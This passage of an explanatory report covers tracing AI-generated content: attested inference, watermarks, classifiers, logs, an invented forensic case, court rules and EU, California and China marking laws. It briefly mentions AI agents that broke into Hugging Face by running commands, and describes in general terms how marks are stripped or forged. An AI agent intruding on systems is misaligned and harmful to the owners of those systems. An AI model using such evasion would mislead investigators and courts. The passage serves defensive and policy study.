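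Re-running the computation is probably the best choice for a regulator who can inspect a provider regularly, and attestation is probably best for a customer who wants a receipt with every answer. A zero-knowledge proof would suit a dispute where neither side trusts the other's hardware, but only if the model is small. None of the three methods can trace text generated elsewhere.

### Who offers attested inference

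Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services rent out machines with TEEs, and Duddu and He consider large generative models practical to run on them. Microsoft also offers Azure's Confidential AI Inferencing, which, according to Bicakci, runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp also uses attestation and was one of the systems affected by the diversion flaw.

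Attested inference services exist mainly to keep customers' prompts private. The customer verifies the machine before sending it anything confidential, and may have no reason to keep the evidence afterwards. An investigator should therefore ask whether the provider signs individual answers, whether the signature covers the weights, and whether the customer saved the receipt. If any answer is no, the provider's log is likely to be more useful than the attestation.

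### Safeguards, evaluations and the use of computing power

The same mechanism can support other claims that AI companies make about their systems, because it does not depend on the output being an essay or a picture. Jin and colleagues apply it to safeguards. When a company says that every answer passes through a particular filter, a user can check the claim without seeing the company's private code.

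Attestation can also verify evaluation results. Bicakci cites earlier work on "attestable audits", which run safety tests inside a TEE. The chip signs a record of which model took which test and what it scored, so outsiders need not trust the auditor's computers or staff. The signed record cannot show that the company reported every run. A developer could test a model ten times and publish only the best signed result, unless it had to register each test before starting.

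Governments also want to know how companies use computing power. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that current rules mostly cover training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but a model can also become more capable by doing more computation when it answers. Signed statements from chips could in principle show which programs ran in a data centre and for how long. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules when models are in use, and found that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial service somewhere.

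That rating concerns whether the technology exists. When Ansari considered who might try to defeat the 20 mechanisms, none was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself. Models on consumer hardware largely escape controls that depend on a cloud company. Signed statements can account for the machines that a company or government declares but cannot reveal undeclared ones, so an inspector has the same difficulty as an investigator with an unsigned text.

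## One case worked from evidence to report

Few disputed items come with a receipt or signed record that settles their source, so an examiner usually has to combine several weaker findings. The case below is invented, and its probabilities are illustrative.

A warehouse worker sues her former employer over an injury. Her evidence includes a picture of a fire exit blocked by pallets. The company says she generated the picture with provider A's image tool, to which she had a subscription, and hires an examiner.

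### Preserving the picture and stating the hypotheses

The worker has lost the phone that she says took the picture. The earliest copy is one she sent to a colleague through a messaging app. The examiner copies the file from the colleague's phone, computes its hash and records how it got there. On the same day the company's lawyers ask A to preserve its records.

The inquiry could end at this stage. If the only copy were a photocopy of a printout, the error rates of the available tests would not apply to it. If the lost phone were found with the original file and the frames taken just before and after it, there might be little left to dispute.

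The examiner then writes down the hypotheses before running any test, so that the results cannot influence the choice:

1. A's tool generated the picture.
2. Another generator made it.
3. A camera took it.

The starting probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% come from evidence other than the tests, such as the worker's testimony and her subscription, and the examiner must not count that evidence again. At a trial, the judge or jury would choose their own starting probabilities. They may not need the tests if the company's security video from that day shows the pallets.

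### The signed record and the watermark

The file has no Content Credentials, which means little for a copy from a messaging app, so the examiner leaves this out of the calculation. A Trusted record that named A and described the picture as generated would have ended the search for a provider, leaving only the account to find. A Trusted camera record would have been strong but not conclusive evidence for the worker, because generated pictures have validated as camera photographs.

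A's detector then finds A's watermark. Suppose it does so with a probability of 0.95 if A's tool made the picture and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. The examiner multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the finding:

A's tool: 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19
another generator: 0.30 × 0.0001 = 0.00003
camera: 0.50 × 0.0001 = 0.00005

Dividing 0.19 by the sum of the three gives a probability of 99.96% for A. However, the figure of 1 in 10,000 covers only marks that appear by accident. A colleague had handled the copy, and somebody might have planted the mark. If the chance of a forged mark is 1% under the other two hypotheses, the probability of A falls to 96%.

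A's watermark carries no account number. If it did, and A confirmed that the number belonged to the worker, the inquiry could properly stop at this step.

### A trace classifier that disagrees

The examiner also runs a trace classifier, which attributes the picture to a different model, B. Suppose the probability of this result is 0.1 if A's tool made the picture, 0.4 if another generator did and 0.2 if a camera did. The 0.4 is an average over all the other generators, of which B is only one. The 0.2 is high because this classifier attributes every picture, even a real photograph, to a model.

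| Stage | A's tool | Another generator | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Watermark found, forgery ignored | 99.96% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Watermark found, 1% chance of forgery | 96.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Classifier names model B | 89.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |

The watermark still favours A over another generator by 95 to 1, while the classifier favours another generator by only 4 to 1. The examiner has to report both results, because leaving out the classifier would overstate the case against the worker. If nobody had measured the classifier's performance on pictures sent through a messaging app, the examiner should not have run it, because there would be no way to tell how much weight its result deserved.

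The answer depends heavily on the 1%, which nobody can measure directly:

| Chance of a forged mark | A after the watermark | A after the classifier as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% |
| 5% | 83% | 63% |
| 10% | 70% | 46% |

A copy taken straight from the worker's phone would justify a lower estimated chance of forgery, because the company and the colleague would have had no opportunity to alter it.

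### Correlated findings and a missing hypothesis

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for any given source, one finding doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose the examiner checks the watermark again with a public detector that reads the same mark. A forged mark that triggered the first detector would very probably trigger the second, so another positive result leaves the probability of A near 96%. Treating the two results as independent would wrongly raise it to 99.96%.

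A second classifier that also names B has the same problem. If its errors were independent of the first classifier's, the probability of A would fall from 90% to 74%. If both learned from the same pictures and make the same mistakes, it would stay at 90%. The examiner can report a range of 74% to 90%, or test both classifiers on the same reference pictures and count how often they are both wrong about the same picture.

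Correlation can also raise the probability that A made the picture. Adding a watermark alters the fine texture that a trace classifier uses. If the 0.1 was measured on unmarked pictures, and the classifier misidentifies A's marked pictures as B's three times in ten, that probability goes back up to 96%.

A larger gap in the list of hypotheses is that A's tool may have marked a picture that it only edited, such as a real photograph that the worker brightened. Suppose 2 of the camera's 50 percentage points belong to this possibility, and that the detector and classifier respond to such a picture with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.2. After both findings, the probability that A's tool generated the picture is then 76% instead of 90%, and the probability of a retouched photograph rises from its starting 2% to 15%. The two findings together are twice as probable for a retouched photograph as for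 a generated picture, so A's tool remains the more probable source only because it started with a higher probability.

### Asking the provider

A's log might show whether the worker uploaded a photograph or typed a prompt, which would help tell these explanations apart. A match with a stored output would settle most of the case. The examiner would then compare the two files and ask who had used the account.

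A answers that it deletes outputs after 30 days. The picture is at least two months old, so the search could not have found it, and the probability for A stays at 90%. If the records had covered the right period and the search found 80% of stored outputs, a failed search would have lowered that probability to 63% in the calculation with three hypotheses. With the records gone, the examiner has no further test to run and writes the report.

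### What courts ask of the picture and of the examiner

American federal courts apply different standards to the picture and to the examiner's opinion about it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the picture is what the worker says it is. Her testimony that she took it would normally be enough to put it before the jury, which would then decide whether to believe her.

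The examiner's opinion must meet Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. The company must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and its known or potential error rate.

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, includes a draft note that turns these demands into questions about AI systems. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. The note, which has no legal force, would have judges consider:

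- whether the training data represent the kind of case at hand, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing side have access to it;
- whether the opposing side has received enough information about how and why the system works.

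Under the note, a judge should usually find a result unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but an expert can overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. That exception matters for neural watermark detectors and trace classifiers, whose individual decisions are hard to explain.

Vendors may resist such scrutiny. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the most capable detection tools are proprietary and that their makers are reluctant to reveal how they work. Pindrop's account of the Biden robocall would have left most of the questions above unanswered.

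Courts may also want to see how the examiner used AI. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge ordered one side to produce the prompts its expert had given to an AI program, because the other side is entitled to question an expert's methodology. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that the order is on hold until the district judge reviews it. An examiner who asks a chatbot to help interpret a picture should therefore save the whole exchange.

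### The proposed federal rules

The committee has worked on two proposals, and neither is in force. Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It could apply when a paralegal uploads a picture to a public watermark detector and prints the result. Under the May 2026 draft, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would have to give the other side notice.

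The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version of the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department thought Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence. The American Association for Justice objected that the rule might catch routine material such as surveillance footage and location data, and other critics feared that only wealthy litigants could afford the necessary experts. After receiving more than 70 written comments, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it.

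Rule 901(c) would deal with alleged deepfakes. A party that calls an item AI-generated would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. According to Furman's report, testimony from a witness who knows the item would not ordinarily be enough to show this.

In the warehouse case, the watermark would probably satisfy the first requirement. The worker would then need a probability above 50% that the picture is authentic, and the three-hypothesis calculation gives the camera about 5%. But a judge who found her very credible might start at 95% for a camera, 2% for A's tool and 3% for another generator. The same findings would then give the camera and A's tool about 48% each. The draft also covers items fabricated "in part", so the parties could still argue about a retouched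 photograph.

After six meetings, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had prepared but not approved Rule 901(c), according to its 2026 agenda. The committee wants a text ready in case courts need one. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed 931 judges, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Only 15 reported having dealt with deepfake issues, though Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* says a majority of respondents favoured a rule.

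Baker Botts also describes the expert panels that the committee held in Boston on 15 October 2026, where representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned that it will become harder to tell whether audio and video are authentic. Panellists also struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software. The distinction would matter to an examiner, because a trace classifier looks like AI, checking a digital signature looks like ordinary software, and counting green tokens with a secret key could be argued either way. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

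Ontario may move sooner. *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (Legal 500, 2026), by a member of the subcommittee that drafted them, describes proposed rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts behind AI-generated evidence. In November 2026 the rules were awaiting the provincial attorney general's approval.

### What judges have done so far

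Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, in which a California judge noticed that people in the plaintiffs' videos spoke in a monotone and that their mouths did not match their words. The court concluded that AI had altered some of the exhibits and dismissed the case permanently. It still suspected many others but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them.

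In the Canadian case *R. v. Flett*, the accused claimed that Snapchat videos of them with a handgun were deepfakes. The court held that the accused had merely raised the "spectre of AI", and relied partly on testimony that the videos matched the accused's appearance at arrest. Courts in *R. v. Medow* and *Head v. John Doe* also used the surrounding facts to reject such claims.

By Blakes's account, the judges decided these cases on what they could see and on ordinary corroboration. The cases therefore give little guidance on how a court would weigh a watermark that conflicts with a trace, but they do suggest that the warehouse worker's best evidence might be a colleague who remembers the pallets.

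### What the report should contain

A sound report lets the other side's expert repeat the work and lets the court substitute its own starting probabilities. In the warehouse case it would include:

- The question and the hypotheses, with the date on which the examiner wrote them down. The retouched photograph belongs on the list, along with an admission that the examiner added it late.
- The file's hash, the device it came from and every known step between the alleged camera and the examiner.
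- The candidate set. The report should list the generators that the classifier knows and state that the set is open.
- The name, version, settings and date of use of every tool, and the date of the trust list used to look for a signed record.
- Error rates on comparable material, here pictures sent through the same messaging app, with the number of pictures tested. If none of n unmarked pictures sets off a detector, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 pictures without a false alarm.
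- Every result, including the classifier's disagreement and any test that failed.
- The strength of the findings, kept apart from the starting probabilities. With a 1% chance of forgery, the two findings together are about 24 times as probable if A's tool generated the picture as if another generator did, and about 48 times as probable as if a camera took it and nobody edited it. They are half as probable as if somebody had retouched a real photograph in A's tool.
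- The assumptions behind those figures, above all the 1% and the independence of the two tests, with the result under other plausible values.
- What the examiner could not test. The original file is lost, and A has deleted its records for the period. The examiner had no access to some other providers' watermark detectors. Nobody has measured how often people forge A's mark.

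## Choosing which methods to build in

Several gaps in the warehouse report, such as the deleted records, came from decisions that provider A had made long before anyone disputed the picture. A developer that chooses differently gives later investigators stronger evidence, but usually gives its users less privacy. Platforms also affect which evidence survives, because their software keeps or discards a file's signed record at upload. Regulators can require marks that companies would not add on their own.

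### Seven methods compared

The table rates each method as companies or researchers had built it by late 2026. The ratings are judgements, and a particular product may do better or worse. "Ordinary copying" means pasting, screenshots and uploads by people who are not hiding anything.

| Method | Most specific answer | Provider must cooperate | Covers open-weight models | Survives ordinary copying | Resists removal | Resists forgery | Who can check | Cost to privacy |
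|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator traces | Model, often only the family | No | Yes, but confuses close relatives | Text yes, media partly | Poor | Poor | Anyone with reference outputs | Low |
| Text watermark | Provider, or account with a key per customer | Yes | Only with a mark in the weights | Yes, if the text is long enough | Poor against paraphrase and translation | Moderate | Whoever the key holder admits | Low, but high with a key per customer |
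| Media watermark | Provider, or account with a customer identifier | Yes | Only with a mark in the weights | Good | Moderate, but poor against skilled attackers | Moderate, if the mark depends on the content | The provider, or the public through its detector | Low, but high with a customer identifier |
| Ownership mark | The model, never the item | The developer plants it | Yes | Does not apply | Varies, since fine-tuning or merging may erase it | Moderate | Whoever has the secret prompts | None for users |
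| Content Credentials | Provider, product and time | Yes | Rarely | Poor | None | Strong while keys stay secret, though signers can mislead | Anyone | Moderate, since a certificate can identify a device or author |
| Provider logs | Account, prompt and time | Yes | Only on hosted services | Good for media and long text | Users cannot delete entries, but heavy rewriting defeats the search | Strong against outsiders | The provider | High |
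| Hardware attestation | Program and weights | Yes | Yes, on suitable hardware | Poor | None | Strong against users, weaker against the machine's owner | Anyone with the receipt | Low, unless the check requires the prompt |

No method does well on every criterion. Identifying the account that generated the content requires a log or a watermark that identifies the customer, and those methods also intrude most on privacy. Content Credentials and attestation receipts are the hardest to forge, but they are lost when someone takes a screenshot of the content.

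The privacy risk of a customer identifier depends on who can read it. If a public detector returned it, anyone could link pictures a customer had posted under different names, even without knowing who the customer was. A provider can avoid this by having the public detector return only yes or no, and reading the identifier only when an investigator has legal authority to request it.

### Five situations

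Watermarks work best when a user pastes a chatbot's essay into a form or posts a generated picture without thinking about its source. Most everyday cases are probably of this kind. A watermark is faint in short texts, so the provider can tell whether its model wrote them only by checking its logs.

When a platform recompresses files, the signed record disappears and generator traces weaken, but a good media watermark usually survives. The platform can prevent most of the loss because it receives the intact file at upload. It can validate the record then, keep it, and sign the compressed version as a further step in the file's history. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms explore signing media they edit or transform, and that they let users download the complete record. This should cost less than recovering the source later from a damaged copy.

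Someone trying to remove marks can defeat every method that travels with the content. Young and colleagues expect states and other advanced attackers to get past signed records, watermarks and perceptual hashes. But the user cannot reach the provider's log, and a picture usually has to look much the same to keep its message, so a perceptual hash may still find it. A provider can also make removal harder to confirm, for instance by embedding two watermarks, opening a detector for one to the public and keeping the other for investigators. Young and colleagues suggest multiple watermarks or unique keys as safeguards before anyone opens a detector. For classifiers that detect AI content, they suggest limiting queries and withholding scores. Examiners need the scores, so they should have separate access.

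Someone trying to frame a provider may forge its mark, or may use its real tool to make a small edit to a genuine photograph. A log that records whether the user uploaded a photograph helps detect the second trick. The log has to be nearly complete to guard against a forged mark. In the earlier example, a 1 in 100 chance of forgery cut the likelihood ratio of a watermark from 3,000 to about 30. If a log search finds 80% of what the provider generated, a failed search lowers the ratio to 6, which still favors the provider as the source. If the search finds 99%, a failed search lowers the ratio to 0.3, which favors a different source. This assumes that the log covers the right period and that the two findings are independent.

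An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no log and can usually skip the watermark and the signed record. A mark in the weights may survive, and traces may identify the model family, but neither can identify the person. Young and colleagues see ordinary AI detectors as the main defence against such models. They speculate that detectors could be around 95% accurate on images and videos that come from known generators and haven't been altered to evade detection, but they cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70%. Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine made the item.

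### Marking the synthetic or signing the real

Supporters of marking synthetic content point out that a small number of companies run the most popular generators, and each can add marks automatically without users having to do anything. The EU and California have based their laws mainly on this approach.

Kherraz (2025) argues in *On-Device Watermarking* that this is backwards. Watermarking works only if the vast majority of providers and users adopt it, which would take an agreement among many countries. Even then, people could still run their own models without marks, and small countries could attract AI companies with looser rules. He worries more about forged marks, because the public would stop trusting a system that labels genuine pictures as AI-generated.

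Kherraz would instead sign genuine content inside the device that captures it. In a camera, he would place a signing chip with its own keys directly after the converter that turns the sensor's electrical charges into bits, and have manufacturers license the design. The signature would then feed into a C2PA record. His precedent is Blu-ray, whose manufacturers must obtain licences and keys, and whose licensing body can revoke a compromised key. There are far fewer camera makers than AI models, so governments could regulate them more easily. Signed times and places would also expose old photographs passed off as new, a common kind of misinformation that involves no AI. Kherraz exempts text, which no sensor captures, and thinks research on AI watermarks should focus on it.

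The two approaches differ in what a viewer can conclude about a picture with no mark or signature. As a made-up example, suppose 20% of the pictures in a feed are synthetic and nobody forges marks or signatures.

| Pictures that still carry a readable mark or signature | Chance that a picture without one is synthetic |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 30% of the synthetic ones | 15% |
| 75% of the synthetic ones | 6% |
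| 5% of the genuine ones | 21% |
| 90% of the genuine ones | 71% |

Marking synthetic pictures becomes useful gradually as more companies take part, although people who intend to deceive will avoid those companies. If genuine pictures are signed instead, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing signature until nearly every camera and platform supports signing. Even in the bottom row, 29% of the unsigned pictures are genuine, and many of those would come from people with older cameras. Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more sceptical of content without a signed record, which they say could harm citizens who film human rights abuses.

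Kherraz's comparison with Blu-ray is weaker than it looks, because a player refuses a disc that lacks the right keys, while nothing prevents people from viewing and believing an unsigned photograph. The chip would also sign a photograph of a screen, and cameras that already sign pictures have produced valid signatures on AI-generated images. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot give high-confidence results without a protected zone in its hardware. They consider the problem manageable on current phones but especially hard on personal computers, whose owners can modify any program.

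Edits cause more trouble. Kherraz acknowledges that people almost never see an unedited original and that the last edit could replace the whole picture with a generated one. He relies on browsers to make it easy to compare the edited picture with the original, and on enough viewers to do so.

He also acknowledges a privacy problem. If a camera has only one key, anyone can collect its pictures from the web and look for clues to the photographer, which could endanger journalists. If many cameras share a key, one hacked camera discredits them all. As a compromise, he prefers giving each chip a set of keys and having it pick one at random for each picture. With 1,000 keys, the chance that any two of 20 published pictures share a key is about 17%, but with 100 pictures it is over 99%, so this protects an occasional witness much better than a working photographer. Microsoft has released a prototype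 that aims to hide the signer's identity while keeping the signature verifiable.

Signing genuine photos on the device is most valuable to someone whose real picture others call fake. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against such a claim. But a signature on a real photo does not help anyone find out who made a fake one, so on-device signing can only supplement marks and logs for attribution. A regulator can pursue both approaches, since different companies would do the work.

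### Building traceability in or inferring it later

Another argument is that developers must build in traceability because inferring the source from the content alone will fail. The impossibility proof by Cebrian and colleagues supports this only weakly, because it assumes an adversary who chooses the texts. The error rates measured on new model versions and unlisted models are a better reason for concern.

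A developer should not leave attribution of a short text to statistics. But engineered marks require cooperation, and when someone uses a local model, an investigator may have only traces. In the attack on Hugging Face, ordinary company records also helped identify the source without any engineered mark.

A developer can also, with little effort, make later inferences about a text's source more reliable. It can archive sample outputs from each model version before retiring it, so that examiners have suitable reference texts. It can also offer to compute how probable a disputed text is under its own closed model. Neither step affects users' privacy much.

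### Layers and Microsoft's 60 combinations

Microsoft's report supports combining methods. Young and colleagues considered media that a provider generates and signs in a secure cloud service. Each item has a signed record, a watermark that points to the record, and a perceptual hash, and they assumed that the provider keeps a database for each of the three. Checking the signed record has three possible outcomes, while checking the watermark and checking the hash have five each. Of the 75 combinations, they identified 60 that could result from known attacks and errors, and sorted them into five verdicts.

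The 20 combinations that give high confidence come down to two routes:

1. The signed record is present and validates, and its hash matches the file.
2. The watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file.

The 60 combinations are possible outcomes, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues note that some are much more likely than others, and that the check will find nothing in most files until signed records become more common.

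Both routes require the file's content to match the hash. The watermark can therefore give high confidence for a file that has lost only its record, but not for a copy a platform has recompressed. In the report's comparison, none of the methods resists deliberate removal, even when a provider uses all three.

Young and colleagues recommend that providers start with a signed record and a linked watermark. Perceptual hashes do not provide a third way to reach high confidence, and storing them at scale is expensive.

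Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the report, warns that a visible label without a signed record behind it may confuse people if it is forged and discourage them from checking further if it is genuine.

Layering also creates new work. A watermark that points to a stored record is much less useful if the store closes, and Young and colleagues leave open whether companies should run their own stores or share one. The provider also has to decide in advance what its checker will show when the layers disagree. Young and colleagues would show the public only high-confidence results and give investigators access to the rest. That seems sensible, as long as anyone accused on the basis of a low-confidence result can also see it.

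### The EU's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Businesses and other organisations that use AI systems must visibly label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. These duties began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, providers of systems already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

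On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with Article 50. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, the European Commission (2026) reports. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. Companies that do not sign must still comply, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that they bear the burden of showing that their own methods are adequate.

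Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the main technical requirements:

- Most content needs at least two layers, normally signed and time-stamped metadata plus an invisible watermark.
- Free-form text needs only a watermark, because it cannot carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs none.
- Logging and perceptual hashing are optional.
- Providers must offer a detector, in principle free of charge.
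- By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that nobody has to try each one in turn.

The last requirement could help investigators more than any other. Providers may meet it with a standard interface that sends a query to the right detector, a publicly readable signpost in the content, a detector that several companies share, or something comparable. A shared detector that returned only "AI-generated" would satisfy a curious reader, but it would do little to help an investigator trace the source unless it also reported which company's mark it found.

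The code's metadata requirement is also mainly about detection. Providers must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, while richer details are optional, though the signature still identifies whoever signed. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC, the news industry's standards body, points out that only C2PA currently meets the code's description. Signatories must also keep existing marks on material that users feed into their systems, where technically feasible, and forbid users from intentionally stripping metadata.

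The exemption for short text excludes many of the items that cause disputes, such as social media posts, reviews and phishing emails, but it is technically defensible because detectors often miss watermarks in short text. For longer text, translation can remove the only layer of marking. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code describes logging as more suitable than perceptual hashing for text, but a company can still comply without keeping any logs.

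### California's rules

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day as Article 50, and lawmakers amended it within two months. The amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). It removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers providers of any size whose generative systems are publicly accessible in the state, with some exemptions.

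Providers must put a hidden disclosure into the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, as far as technically feasible. It must contain, or link to, the provider's name, the system and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Certain minor changes do not count as alterations, and a California State Assembly analysis written before the bill passed listed cropping, resizing and file conversion among them. Providers must also offer a free verification tool, which may not output anyone's personal data without that person's informed consent.

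For attribution, California's disclosure is more useful than the minimum in the EU's code because it includes the version and the time. Its unique identifier can also lead to an account if the provider records which account received it. But California's Act does not apply to text. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules call them aligned with California's, but this is true only for media.

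Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out the schedule for further duties. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data in content and show it to users, and websites that host generative systems may not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the hidden disclosure. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must give users a way to include signed or similar data in what they capture, so California will also promote the signing of real content. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

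The hosting rule comes closer than anything else in these laws to addressing the problem of local models. It could make unmarked models harder to find, but it cannot affect copies people have already downloaded.

The platform duty could also spread false information. Young and colleagues, writing about the Act before the amendments, warned that it covers any data in a widely adopted format, which may include unsigned metadata that anyone can edit. An attacker could change the date of a genuine photograph, and a platform would then display the false date as provenance. Platforms can reduce the risk by distinguishing signed from unsigned data.

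Another new law, AB 2713, changes the platforms' duties. The August draft was meant to preserve provenance data even when a user downloads a file, which would help with the recompression problem. The new laws also prohibit deleting a digital watermark, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). This ban may deter companies and popular removal services, but probably not anonymous propagandists.

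### China's rules

According to Young and colleagues, China's regulation on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated and AI-altered content) requires providers to attach symbols to such content and to put conspicuous labels on anything that might mislead the public. It prohibits people and organisations from deleting, altering or concealing the labels. Separate measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

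The deep-synthesis rules also require providers to store log information, which the EU's code leaves optional. The logs let Chinese investigators trace an item to an account more directly, but the authorities can also use them to find anyone whose content they dislike. Before making logs mandatory, a regulator should therefore decide who may search them and how long providers keep them.

### Harms within reach and out of reach

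Marks and records can help most when someone would act differently after learning the source. A newspaper can decline to publish a marked picture. A provider can suspend an account that sells fake receipts, and a customer can prove what a company's chatbot promised. Signed originals can help a politician show that a video is genuine, or stop a politician from dismissing a genuine video as a deepfake.

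Other harms do not depend on deception. A sexual image made without someone's consent is humiliating even if it carries a prominent AI label. Attribution can help find and punish the person who made it, but only after the harm has begun and only if that person used a service that keeps records.

These methods also help less when people have to act before the content can be checked. A relative who hears a cloned voice on the phone asking for money has no file to check, and neither did the voters who answered the New Hampshire robocall. A watermark that survived the call would help the police afterwards, but to protect the person on the line, the phone company would have to check the audio during the call.

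Young and colleagues assessed 14 kinds of risk, from harassment and blackmail to phishing and disinformation. An internal analysis found that combining methods could bring additional benefits, but that for some risks each method would do little to reduce the resulting harm. They do not publish the scores, so a regulator cannot use them to set priorities.

Some harms involve no content to mark. Article 50 covers audio, images, video and text, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage by running commands, and the evidence was in the two companies' logs. A developer whose models can act on other people's computers therefore needs to keep detailed records of those actions, whatever it decides about marking content.
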